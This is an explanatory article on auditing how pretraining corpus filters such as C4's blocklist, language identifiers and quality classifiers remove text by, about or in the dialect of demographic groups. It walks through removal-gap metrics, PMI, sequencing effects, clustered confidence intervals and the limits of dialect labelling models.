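# Measuring which demographic groups a pretraining corpus filter removes

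## Pretraining filters and the question an audit asks

A large language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a collection of text that now runs to trillions of words, most of it copied from the public web. Developers use pretraining filters, which are rules or models, to select which documents stay in the corpus. In the larger recent corpora, these filters discard far more than they keep. A demographic audit compares how often a filter removes documents connected with different groups of people. A group's removal rate is the number of its documents that the filter removes divided by the number that reached the filter. The removal gap is the difference or ratio between two groups' removal rates.

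This is harder than it sounds because "connected with" can mean several different things, and web pages rarely include a record of who wrote them.

### From Common Crawl to C4

Most open corpora start from data collected by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has crawled billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the results away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had been trained on a filtered version of this data. Common Crawl provides each page as raw HTML and as extracted plain text.

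Common Crawl is a biased sample of the web. Its crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, which, as Baack points out, makes the sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. An audit of a filter cannot detect that loss, because pages that were never crawled don't reach the filter and so don't count towards any group's removal rate.

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is the filtered version of Common Crawl that auditors know best. Raffel and colleagues built it at Google from Common Crawl's text for April 2019 and described it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Suppose that text included a clinic's page on how to get an HIV test. C4 keeps the page only if a language identifier, a model that estimates which language a document is in, gives it a probability of at least 0.99 of being English.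 It then keeps only lines that have at least three words and end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark, which removes the clinic's menu and its table of opening hours. It also removes any line containing the word "Javascript". The page must have at least five sentences and must not contain the placeholder phrase "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, which the builders took as a sign of computer code. C4 keeps only one copy of any three consecutive sentences that appear more than once in the collection.

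Our clinic's page could pass all of those checks and still fail the blocklist, which removes any document containing a listed word. C4 uses the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", which includes "sex", so it removes an entire page on HIV testing even if the word appears only once.

Raffel and colleagues published the scripts for making C4, but running them costs thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, therefore put three ready-made versions online:

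| Version | Filters applied | Documents | Tokens (words and punctuation marks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.EN.NOCLEAN | English check only | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST | Everything except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4.EN | Everything | 365 million | 156 billion |

An audit needs the text from both before and after a filter is applied. An auditor with only the finished corpus might find that a group's writing makes up 0.1% of the documents, but couldn't tell whether the filter removed more of that group's writing or the crawler never collected it. With both versions, the auditor can examine the removed documents directly. Subtracting C4.EN from C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST, for example, leaves only the documents that the blocklist removed.

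The blocklist removed about 30 million documents, under 8% of those that reached it, but they contained 42 billion tokens, or 21% of the text. The average removed document had roughly 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the average document that passed. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word, so if one group's pages tend to be longer than another's, some of the removal gap between them may come from length.

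Pornography made up a minority of what the blocklist removed. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and the largely sexual clusters contained 31% of the documents. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

The three versions are of limited use for an audit. Even the least filtered one has been through the English check, so an auditor can't use it to find out whose English that check rejected. A set of rules then removes about 700 million documents between the first version and the second, and an auditor would have to rerun those rules one at a time to learn which rule removed what.

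### How each type of filter decides

A blocklist filter removes any document that contains a listed word, however often the word appears and whatever the writer meant by it. According to Dodge and colleagues, the list behind C4 was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Blocking a harmless word does very little harm there. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German corpus with a less strict filter, which removes a page only when listed words make up a large enough share of it, so a single profanity is not enough to remove a long document. Developers also keep lists of web addresses, mostly for pornography and spam, and remove pages from those addresses without examining the text.

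Heuristic rules count surface features such as length, symbols, repeated passages or punctuation, and compare the count with a fixed threshold. They account for most of the removal. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, states that out of about 253 billion documents, length rules removed 103 billion, symbol rules 57 billion and repetition rules 32 billion. Small changes to a rule have large effects at this scale. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found that C4's end-punctuation rule alone removed around 30% of all tokens. They replaced it with a rule that drops a document only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removed about 10%. Nobody wrote these rules with demographic groups in mind, but people often leave the full stops out of forum posts, chat and verse, so a group that does more of its writing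 in those forms will lose more of it.

A language identifier gives a document a probability for each language it covers, and the corpus builder picks a cut-off. C4 used a cut-off of 0.99 for English. FineWeb and Olmo 3 use a different identifier, fastText, with a cut-off of 0.65. The cut-off matters most for documents whose English differs from the identifier's training text. Such a document can score higher for English than for any other language and still fall short of 0.99. The share of documents removed also depends on when the check runs. In Olmo 3 it ran after most of the other rules and removed more than a tenth of the documents that reached it, or 2.4% of the original pool.

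A toxicity classifier learns from examples labelled by people to score text for hateful, obscene or abusive content, and the corpus builder removes text that scores above a threshold. Because the classifier can weigh words together, it need not penalise a clinic's page for using the word "sex". But it also reproduces the labellers' judgements, including any tendency to judge one community's ordinary speech as rude. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found several such classifiers in use, including Perspective (an online scoring service), profanity-check (a small program), and a fastText model that the builders of Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, trained on labelled comments.

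A quality classifier scores a document by how closely it resembles text that someone has chosen as good, so its scores depend heavily on that choice. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Baack objects to using Reddit as a yardstick because its users are mostly white and male. For the Olmo 3 classifier, the examples of good text were machine-written instructions, logs of conversations with chatbots, and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The negative examples were ordinary web pages. The criteria in *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French models, are accuracy, clarity, coherence, depth, usefulness and grammar. The grammar criterion matters for an audit because a rater who judges grammar by standard English will mark a dialect down.

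### What recent open corpora use

Commercial developers mostly keep their filters secret, so the evidence on current practice comes from open projects, whose filters resemble one another. *FLUX* (2026), which presents a new filtering pipeline, describes the core design of existing pipelines as largely homogeneous, with language identification, rules against repetition and rough quality thresholds. The pattern also holds outside English. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) begins filtering its Portuguese corpus with a URL blocklist, then applies two language identifiers in turn.

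Since C4, filters have increasingly used classifiers trained to predict a language model's rating of a page. These filters follow the pattern of FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues made by filtering their own corpus, FineWeb. They used Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with grade-school and middle-school knowledge as the standard. Rating the entire corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings and kept only documents with a predicted score of at least 3. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, reports that this removed about 92% of FineWeb.

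Recent projects still use this method. In October 2026, the Japanese LLM-jp project reported in its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* that it had rebuilt the classifier with ratings from an open-source model and scored all 24.5 billion FineWeb documents. The Hindi corpus in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) uses a language model's judgements of both toxicity and educational quality. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) starts with text that has already passed an educational filter and keeps only the roughly 16% that scores above the median on all three of factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure.

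Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% to 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted. The rewriting model may have altered some content, and the experiment did not involve dialect. But if style alone can change whether a page is accepted, it is reasonable to suspect that the filter could reject a group's pages because of how the group writes.

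Word blocklists seem to be growing less common. Penedo and colleagues do not mention C4's blocklist among the C4 rules they tested, and the web-filtering steps in *Olmo 3* include neither a list of words banned from the text nor a toxicity classifier. The audits are therefore somewhat behind current practice. The best-documented case concerns a filter that removed under 8% of the documents reaching it, while newer corpora rely on classifiers that can remove over 90%.

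Olmo 3's quality classifier sorts the documents on each topic into 20 tiers, and the tier determines how many times a document appears in training. In the report's example, the bottom 40% never appear and the top 5% appear seven times. A removal rate doesn't measure this repetition, so two groups could have identical removal rates and still supply very unequal amounts of training text.

### Text by a group, about it, and in its dialect

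Audits often conflate three questions: whether the filter removes text by members of a group, whether it removes text about the group, and whether it removes text in a dialect associated with the group.

The answers can differ because a document can belong to one class and neither of the others. If the group is African Americans, a Black accountant's guide to depreciation, written in standard business English with no mention of race, is text by the group only. A white law professor's article on housing discrimination against Black families is text about the group only. A headphone review belongs only to the dialect class if a Puerto Rican teenager who grew up in Harlem writes it in African American English, the rule-governed variety that many but not all African Americans use.

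A blocklist may remove the professor's article if the article quotes a slur from a court record. A language identifier or a quality classifier is more likely than a blocklist to remove the headphone review. The accountant's guide contains almost nothing that would trigger a filter, so filters will probably treat it like any other guide to depreciation. An audit that looked only at such pages could report no gap even while the dialect was disappearing from the corpus.

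Dodge and colleagues' abstract says the C4 blocklist disproportionately removes text "from and about minority individuals", which goes a little beyond what they measured. They measured the removal of documents that mention certain identities, such as "gay" or "lesbian", and of documents whose dialect a model labelled as African American or Hispanic-aligned English. These measurements don't establish how often the filter removed pages by Black, Hispanic or gay authors.

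### Why the author is missing

Researchers can hardly measure directly which demographic groups' writing a filter removes from Common Crawl, because a page's text seldom includes its author's name, let alone the author's race or sexuality. Common Crawl also takes only a sample of the pages on each site, so it may include a writer's article but not their biography. Some text has no single author, such as web pages written by companies or committees and the many patents in C4 that were machine-translated into English.

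An auditor could train a model to infer a writer's group from the writing, but Dodge and colleagues reject this as "both infeasible and ethically questionable". The ethical objection is fairly strong. The model would label people's race or sexuality without their consent, and a correct guess might expose something they had kept private. It would also have to treat certain ways of writing as typical of a group, which is close to the stereotyping the audit is supposed to detect. But an auditor who uses no labels cannot find a gap between groups, so a filter that harms one of them would go on doing so unnoticed. The usual compromise is a proxy label, an observable mark such as dialect or place that stands in for the author's unknown group.

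Auditors use four kinds of method. The first is to label documents by dialect, or to run a filter on text whose dialect is already known. The second is to count identity terms and the names of known people, which measures text about a group. The third is to use evidence of where a text comes from, either its place of origin or what its author says about themselves on the site. The fourth is to build counterfactual pairs, two versions of one text that differ only in a group-related trait, and see whether the filter treats them differently. With these pairs, the auditor doesn't have to guess who wrote anything, but at least one text in each pair is one that nobody posted.

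## How a removal gap is calculated

An auditor can compare two groups' removal rates in several correct ways, and these can give very different impressions of the same filter.

### One gap, several numbers

Dodge and colleagues used a model to label documents by dialect and found that C4's blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. If the labels are right, the blocklist removed 420 of every 1,000 documents in African American English and kept 580, while it removed 62 of every 1,000 in White-aligned English and kept 938.

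| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in removal rates | 42% − 6.2% | 35.8 percentage points |
| Ratio of removal rates | 42 ÷ 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Ratio of retention rates | 58 ÷ 93.8 | 0.62 |

The blocklist kept most documents in African American English, although "6.8 times as likely to be removed" sounds as if it removed nearly all of them. The difference in removal rates is closer to a plain count of the loss, at 358 extra removals per 1,000 documents. The retention ratio makes the gap look smallest, but it comes closest to describing what a model trains on. By Dodge and colleagues' figures, C4 had about 12 documents in African American English for every 10,000 in White-aligned English before the blocklist. Multiplying that by the retention ratio, 0.62, gives the roughly 7 per 10,000 that remained afterwards.

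An auditor can also measure the change in a group's share of the whole corpus. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the same dialect model to C4 and counted 447,032 documents in African American English before the blocklist and 280,604 after it. The dialect's share of the corpus fell from 0.113% to 0.077%. An auditor could report this as a fall of 0.036 percentage points or as the loss of about a third of the dialect's share, which sounds much larger. The new share equals the old one multiplied by the group's retention rate and divided by the retention rate for all documents. So a group's share can rise even when a filter removes most of its documents, if the filter removes a larger fraction of everyone else's.

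These counts also show why auditors should publish raw numbers. Deas and colleagues' totals imply a removal rate of 37%, while Dodge and colleagues reported 42% using the same model and list. Dodge and colleagues' figures are also slightly inconsistent with each other. White-aligned English makes up 97.8% of C4, so the overall removal rate should be close to that dialect's 6.2%, but the document counts before and after the blocklist give 7.6%. Perhaps the dialect rates came from a sample, or the model left some documents unlabelled. Both discrepancies are larger than the reported precision suggests, but neither threatens the finding of a large gap.

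The choice between a ratio and a difference matters most when a filter removes very little or nearly everything. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several filters on web text that names people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus removed 0.3% of the mentions of Western men and 0.9% of the mentions of Western women, a ratio of 3 and a difference of 0.6 percentage points. A quality classifier trained to favor pages popular on Reddit removed 44.6% of the men's mentions and 33.1% of the women's, a ratio of only 1.3 but a difference of 11.5 points. The ratio makes the toxicity classifier look more lopsided, even though it barely changes the balance between men and women in the text.

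At the other extreme, suppose a strict educational filter removes 92% of group B's documents and 96% of group A's. The removal ratio is only 1.04, but the filter keeps 8% of B's documents and 4% of A's, which halves A's presence relative to B's. Recent filters often remove most of the documents they receive, so an audit that reports only the removal ratio can miss a large gap. Publishing both removal rates is safest, because readers can calculate the difference and the removal and retention ratios from them.

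### Pointwise mutual information

For documents that mention an identity, Dodge and colleagues reported pointwise mutual information, or PMI, a measure of how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. Here one event is that a document contains a term such as "lesbian", and the other is that the blocklist removes the document:

PMI = log [ P(term and removed) ÷ ( P(term) × P(removed) ) ]

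This looks unlike a removal rate, but it is one in disguise. Dividing P(term and removed) by P(term) gives the share of documents with the term that the filter removes. The formula therefore reduces to:

PMI = log [ removal rate of documents with the term ÷ overall removal rate ]

Suppose a blocklist removes 76,000 of a million hypothetical documents, or 7.6%. If 1,000 of the million contain a certain term and the blocklist removes 400 of those, their removal rate is 40%, about 5.3 times the overall rate. The PMI is the natural logarithm of that ratio, or about 1.7. A PMI of zero would mean that documents with the term were removed at the overall rate.

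The size of a PMI is easy to misjudge because it is logarithmic and depends on the base. A PMI of 2 means a removal rate 7.4 times the overall rate with natural logarithms, but 4 times with base 2. PMI also compares each term with the whole corpus, not with another group. To compare two terms, an auditor subtracts one PMI from the other, which gives the logarithm of the ratio of their removal rates.

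A positive PMI alone is weak evidence of unequal treatment, because the length effect would tend to give even a neutral term a positive PMI. It is more useful to compare terms that appear in documents of similar length.

### From scores to removals

Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on web documents in African American English and in White-aligned English. They put the scores on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then compared the average scores for the two dialects. For 13 of the 16 filters, African American English came out as more likely to be removed. This is good evidence of the direction of each filter's removal gap, but it doesn't show how many documents each dialect would lose, because that depends on the cutoff score the corpus builder chooses.

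Suppose both groups' scores form bell curves of the same width, with group A's curve 0.3 standard deviations below group B's. A lenient cutoff that removes 10% of B's documents removes about 16% of A's. A strict cutoff that keeps 10% of B's documents keeps about 6% of A's. The gap between the groups' average scores is the same in both cases, but the retention ratio is 0.93 with the lenient cutoff and 0.57 with the strict one.

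If one group's scores are more spread out, the group with the higher average can lose a larger share of its documents, depending on the cutoff. Suppose all ten of group A's documents score 2 out of 5, while five of group B's ten documents score 1 and the other five score 4. B has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. With a cutoff of 1.5, the filter removes half of B's documents and none of A's. With a cutoff of 3, it removes all of A's documents and half of B's.

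The gap between two groups can depend on how strict the cutoff is. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of websites whose creators describe themselves, compared individuals' sites with organisations' sites under a strict cutoff, which kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, and a lenient one, which removed only the bottom tenth. With a quality classifier based on pages that Reddit users had linked to, the strict cutoff kept 14% of individuals' pages and 9% of organisations', which raised the individuals' share of the collection from 25% to 34.5%. The lenient cutoff removed 10% of each, so the individuals' share stayed at 25%. With a classifier based on pages that Wikipedia cites, the strict cutoff kept a very slightly larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations', and the lenient cutoff kept a very slightly smaller share.

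An audit should use the same cutoff as the corpus builder, but builders use different cutoffs. *AboutMe* lists projects that required a probability of 0.50 from the fastText language identifier and another that required 0.65. Some builders, including GPT-3's, had no fixed cutoff for quality. They sampled documents according to their scores, so a low-scoring page had a small chance of being kept. In that case, a group's expected removal rate is the average of its documents' probabilities of removal. If the builder's rule is secret, an auditor can at best report removal rates across a range of cutoffs.

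### What goes in the denominator

An auditor can change a removal rate a great deal by choosing a different denominator. Suppose an auditor runs several filters on 1,000 sentences about group A and 1,000 about group B. Filter X flags 15 of the sentences about A and 50 of those about B. All the filters together, including X, flag 20 about A and 100 about B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| X's rate over all sentences | 15 ÷ 1,000 = 1.5% | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% |
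| X's rate over sentences that any filter flagged | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |

X flags group B more than three times as often as group A when the rate is calculated over all sentences. When it is calculated only over sentences that at least one filter flagged, X seems to flag A more often. Both calculations are correct, but only the first gives a removal rate. The 75% means that X flagged three quarters of the sentences about A that any filter flagged. To convert this to a removal rate, an auditor has to multiply it by the share of the group's sentences that any filter flagged, which is 2% for A and 10% for B.

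*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a region. It calculated the rates for each identity within a pool of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. In that pool, C4's word list flagged 47.3% of the sentences that mention men and 61.4% of those that mention women. The pool leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so the list removes a far smaller share of all sentences about men. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the same list over all their mentions of named people, it removed 2.3% for Western men and 4.2% for Western women. Both studies found higher rates for women, so the direction of the gap seems reliable, but the sizes aren't comparable.

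Another of the audit's results is less secure. Hatebase, a list of slurs, flagged 3.5% of the pool's sentences that mention transgender people and 5.7% of those that mention cisgender people. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues attribute the difference to the list's lack of transgender-related words. They may be right, but the denominator could also produce this difference. If C4's word list adds many more sentences about transgender people than about cisgender people to the pool, Hatebase's percentage for transgender people falls, even if Hatebase flags the same share of all sentences about each group.

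The measured removal rate also depends on whether sentences or whole pages are counted. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied word lists sentence by sentence, whereas C4's builders removed a whole page if it contained any listed word. If each sentence had an independent 2.3% chance of containing such a word, a page of 20 sentences would have a 37% chance of removal. The true figure would be lower because listed words tend to cluster on the same pages, but a sentence rate can still badly understate how many pages a group loses.

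### Filters in sequence

Corpus builders run filters one after another, so each filter receives only the documents that passed the earlier ones. In the invented pipeline below, a language identifier runs first and a quality classifier second.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Language identifier removes | 400 (40%) | 100 (10%) |
| Documents left | 600 | 900 |
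| Quality classifier removes | 100 (16.7%) | 150 (16.7%) |
| Documents left at the end | 500 | 750 |

An auditor who measured only the quality classifier would find no gap. But suppose that the classifier, run alone on the full 1,000 documents, would have removed 400 of A's and 200 of B's. This gap doesn't appear in the pipeline because the language identifier had already removed 300 of those 400 documents from A and only 50 of the 200 from B.

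If the builder swaps the two filters, the final corpus is the same, but the removals attributed to each filter change. The quality classifier now removes 40% of A's documents and 20% of B's, and the language identifier removes 16.7% of A's remaining documents and 6.3% of B's. Neither order gives the true contribution of each filter, since both filters would remove many of the same documents. It helps to report each filter's removal rate when run alone, its rate at its actual place in the pipeline, and the whole pipeline's rate.

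Retention rates multiply across stages. Group A keeps 60% of its documents at the first stage and 83.3% of those at the second, so it keeps 0.6 × 0.833, or 50%, overall. Retention ratios multiply in the same way, so several small gaps in the same direction can combine into a large one. After five filters that each have a retention ratio of 0.9, a group's size relative to the other group falls to 59% of its original value.

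Swapping the order of two filters can change the final corpus if either filter's decisions depend on the other documents or on earlier edits. A rule that keeps the top-scoring third of a collection may keep different documents if another filter runs first. C4's rules delete individual lines and also require each page to have at least five sentences, so a page can be long enough before the deletions and too short after them.

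The overlap between filters varies widely. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that profanity-check flagged only about 36% of the sentences that Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged, so running profanity-check first would leave most of those sentences for the Dolma classifier to remove. They also found that the quality classifier based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had marked as harmful. A toxicity filter placed after it would therefore remove a larger share of what it received than the same filter placed before it.

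Most published rates leave out removals by other filters in the pipeline. *AboutMe* tested each filter in isolation and lists as a limitation that builders layer them in practice. The 42% removal rate for C4's blocklist counts only documents that had already passed the English check and the other cleaning rules. If those steps removed African American English more often than White-aligned English, the gap for the whole pipeline is larger than the gap for the blocklist.

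### Pages from one website

An auditor who counts every document in C4 has no sampling error about C4 itself. But many audits use a sample, and most auditors want to draw conclusions about how a filter would treat the next crawl. In either case, the removal rate needs an uncertainty range. The usual formulas make that range too narrow because they treat every page as independent evidence.

Pages from one website often share an author, a subject and a page template, so a filter tends to keep or remove them together. A thousand pages from one song-lyrics site are therefore closer to one independent observation than to a thousand.

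Statisticians measure how similar removal outcomes are within a site with the intraclass correlation, written ρ, which is the share of the total variation that lies between sites. With B pages per site, grouping multiplies the variance of the removal rate by roughly 1 + ρ(B − 1), called the design effect. Suppose an audit has 2,000 pages in African American English, 20 from each of 100 sites, with a removal rate of 42% and a ρ of 0.3. The ordinary 95% interval is 42% plus or minus 2.2 points. The design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7, so the 2,000 pages carry about as much information as 300 independent ones, and the interval widens to plus or minus 5.6 points.

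Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated the effect of ignoring such grouping. The simulation was about text classifier accuracy, but the arithmetic is the same for any proportion. With 5 to 50 people contributing about 30 texts each, a true accuracy of 90% and a ρ of about 0.11, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time.

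Auditors can also widen the interval without estimating ρ, by resampling whole sites. If the sample has 100 sites, the auditor draws 100 sites at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps every page from each site drawn. The auditor then calculates the removal gap, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of results. Each draw should be used for both groups, since one site may have pages from each. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a study of research ideas written by language models, resampling whole groups of related comparisons gave intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling the comparisons one by one. The effect could be much larger for web pages, because a single site can contribute thousands.

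The right unit to resample depends on what the auditor counted. An auditor who counts sentences should resample at least documents, and preferably sites. Even resampling sites may not be enough, because news agencies and advertisers place the same text on many of them. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) warns that resampling by one kind of unit can give intervals that are too narrow when the data are also dependent in a second way.

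Confidence intervals can also be too narrow when the pages come from only a few sites. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, resampling people and keeping all their texts still gave intervals that were too narrow, especially with fewer than 20 people. Anglin recommends either a formula that accounts for both the design effect and the number of people, or a second round of resampling among each person's texts. This problem is most likely in audits of rare dialects and small groups, since a few sites may supply most of their pages.

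Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues resampled by document when they measured how much their filters agreed with one another. For each identity's flag rate, they instead used Wilson intervals, a standard formula that treats every sentence as independent, so those intervals are probably too narrow. For example, they found that C4's word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central America in the flagged pool. A few sites that repeat nearly the same advertisement on many pages could produce such a high rate, and resampling by site would show how much the rate depends on them.

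## Labelling web pages by dialect

An auditor can label pages by dialect without knowing who wrote them, because the labels are based on wording. Both dialect audits of C4 used the model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built to find African American English on Twitter (*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, 2016). Most of the web page matches that native speakers have checked were not African American English. These errors come from how the model learned the dialect and how it scores new text.

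### Learning a dialect from neighbourhoods

Blodgett and colleagues had no large collection of tweets that people had already labelled as African American English, so they used geography instead. They started with an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013 and kept those whose coordinates fell inside a US census blockgroup, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. For each blockgroup, the census gives the percentages of residents who are white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They averaged these percentages over each user's tweets. Someone who sent half their tweets from an 80% Black blockgroup and half from a 40% Black one would get a Black percentage of 60%. The researchers treated this as a rough guide to the user and the neighbourhood, and preferred not to read it as the probability that the user was Black.

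They wanted casual conversation, so they excluded retweets, tweets with links or with three or more hashtags, tweets containing "follow" or "mention", and all tweets by users with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

They then fitted a topic model, which treats a text as a mixture of topics, each a list of word probabilities. The dialect model has a vocabulary of 191,873 words and four topics, one for each census group. It treats every word in a tweet as a draw from one of the topics. A tweet's mixture tends to resemble the user's census percentages but can differ from them. For a user with a Black percentage of 70%, the expected share of the African American topic in a tweet is 70%, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. This variation allows for people who write one tweet in the dialect and the next in standard English.

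Nobody knows which topic a given word came from, so the program works it out by repeated guessing. It goes through the 586 million words one at a time and picks a topic for each. The chance of picking topic k is proportional to:

(frequency of the word in topic k) × (number of the tweet's other words now in topic k + 10 × the user's census share for k)

The first factor is larger for topics in which the word is common, and the second for topics that fit the rest of the tweet and the neighbourhood. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore fall outside the African American topic if its words are typical of other places, which makes the topics more distinct. Blodgett and colleagues ran 300 passes and averaged the last 50.

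The topics fit some groups better than others. An early version had only two topics, one for Black neighbourhoods and one for everywhere else, and Spanish words were assigned to the African American topic. With four topics, they were assigned to the Asian one, along with words from other foreign languages. Users' scores on the Asian topic had a correlation of only 0.29 with the Asian percentage of the population where they tweeted, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three topics and their groups. Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what the Hispanic and Asian topics represented, so they studied only the African American and white ones.

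### How the model scores a new text

A web page comes without coordinates, so the model has to score it from its words alone. It gives every topic the same small starting weight, 1/16, and then splits each word among the topics in proportion to:

(frequency of the word in topic k) × (amount of the text's other words now in topic k + 1/16)

The model repeats this until the numbers settle, and the text's score for a topic is the average share of each word assigned to it. A score of 0.6 for African American English means that the model assigns about 60% of the words to that topic. Auditors usually, and incorrectly, treat the score as the probability that the document is in the dialect.

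A few distinctive words can decide the result. In a simplified model with two topics, African American and white, a four-word text might contain three words that are equally common in both topics and a fourth that is 20 times as common in the African American topic. The model assigns the fourth word almost entirely to the African American topic. This makes that topic more likely for the other three words, and the text's score for it settles at about 0.95.

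The model also ignores word order and can't detect missing words. One of the best-known features of African American English is the zero copula, the omission of a form of "to be", as in "she at work". All three words are ordinary English, so the model can detect the dialect only if the writer also uses distinctive spellings or vocabulary. A page with the dialect's grammar but standard spelling may well be labeled White-aligned.

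### What the 2016 tests established

Blodgett and colleagues considered it impractical to check the tweets by hand, so they tested the model against features that linguists had already documented. They used 31 spellings from earlier studies, all reflecting African American pronunciation, and 30 were at least as likely in the African American topic as in the other topics. The exception, "brotha", seems to have passed into general use. Thirteen of the spellings were at least 100 times as likely in the African American topic, and "iont", meaning "I don't", was about 930 times as likely.

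Blodgett and colleagues also searched for three constructions, using patterns of words and parts of speech. Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly ("I be tripping"), "gone" or "gon" marks the future, and "done" marks a completed action. These were 9 to 14 times as frequent in tweets by users the model aligned strongly with the African American topic as in tweets by users it aligned with the white one. Across individual tweets, all three became more common as the score rose to between 0.7 and 0.8, then less common above that. The researchers suggest this is because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter, at about 7 words against an average of 9.4.

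This is good evidence that known features of the dialect raise a tweet's score. An audit needs evidence that a high-scoring text is in the dialect, and the 2016 tests give much less of that. A word can be typical of Black neighbourhoods because of what people there talk about, such as a musician or a local street, and these words raise the score just as dialect spellings do.

### Removal rates by dialect in C4

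Dodge and colleagues labeled each C4 document with the dialect category that scored highest out of four. The removal rates depend on this rule. They are 42% for African American English, 32% for Hispanic-aligned English, 6.2% for White-aligned English and 7.2% for the rest. The highest score can be below 0.5, so a page that scores 0.35 for African American English and less for each of the others counts as African American English.

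The 32% figure for the Hispanic topic deserves less weight than the 42% figure, because nobody tested that topic against the features of a known dialect. "The rest" is the Asian topic renamed. That topic collected foreign words of all kinds, so its 7.2% figure is not a finding about Asian Americans.

The blocklist and the dialect model both respond to single words, so their decisions are not independent. The list includes a reclaimed slur that, as Dodge and colleagues point out, is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. The slur probably also counts towards the African American topic, so it can both give a page its dialect label and get the page removed. Such a removal loses dialect text if the page really is in the dialect, but an auditor can learn little about the dialect from it if the page was labelled only because of that word.

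The counts by Deas and colleagues imply a removal rate of 37% instead of 42%, although the two audits seem to have started from nearly the same set of pages. Dodge and colleagues put African American English at 0.07% of the finished C4, or about 256,000 documents. If those are the 58% that survived the blocklist, there were about 440,000 before it was applied, give or take 30,000 for rounding, which is close to Deas and colleagues' 447,032. The audits therefore differ mainly in how many documents survived. At a 42% removal rate, Deas and colleagues would have found about 259,000 surviving documents, about 21,000 fewer than they did.

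A difference in how the two teams matched words could explain this. Deas and colleagues describe applying the blocklist themselves to find the pages it would remove, and a program that handles plurals, punctuation or phrases slightly differently from C4's original code would remove a different set. Neither paper gives enough detail to settle the matter, but using a removal rate of 37% raises the retention ratio between African American English and White-aligned English only from 0.62 to 0.67.

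### The dialect's share of twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues also ran the model on 11 other open corpora. They scanned eight of the twelve in full and took samples of about 250 gigabytes from the four largest.

| Corpus | Documents examined | Labelled African American English | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 176 million | 684,099 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
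| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| C4 before the blocklist | 395 million | 447,032 | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 2,684 | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 165 million | 53,937 | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 38 million | 10,470 | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 238 million | 317,178 | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 105 million | 11,673 | 0.01% |
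| RedPajama | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |

The abstract's range of 0.007% to 0.18% excludes FineWeb-Edu, which Deas and colleagues treat as a baseline because its filter deliberately keeps only educational text. In two of the sampled rows, the reported share doesn't match the counts, which give 0.39% rather than 0.18% for RedPajama-v2 and 0.13% rather than 0.02% for Olmo-mix. The team may have averaged the shares of individual files without weighting them by size. RedPajama-v2 has the highest share either way, but using the counts would move Olmo-mix from near the bottom to second place.

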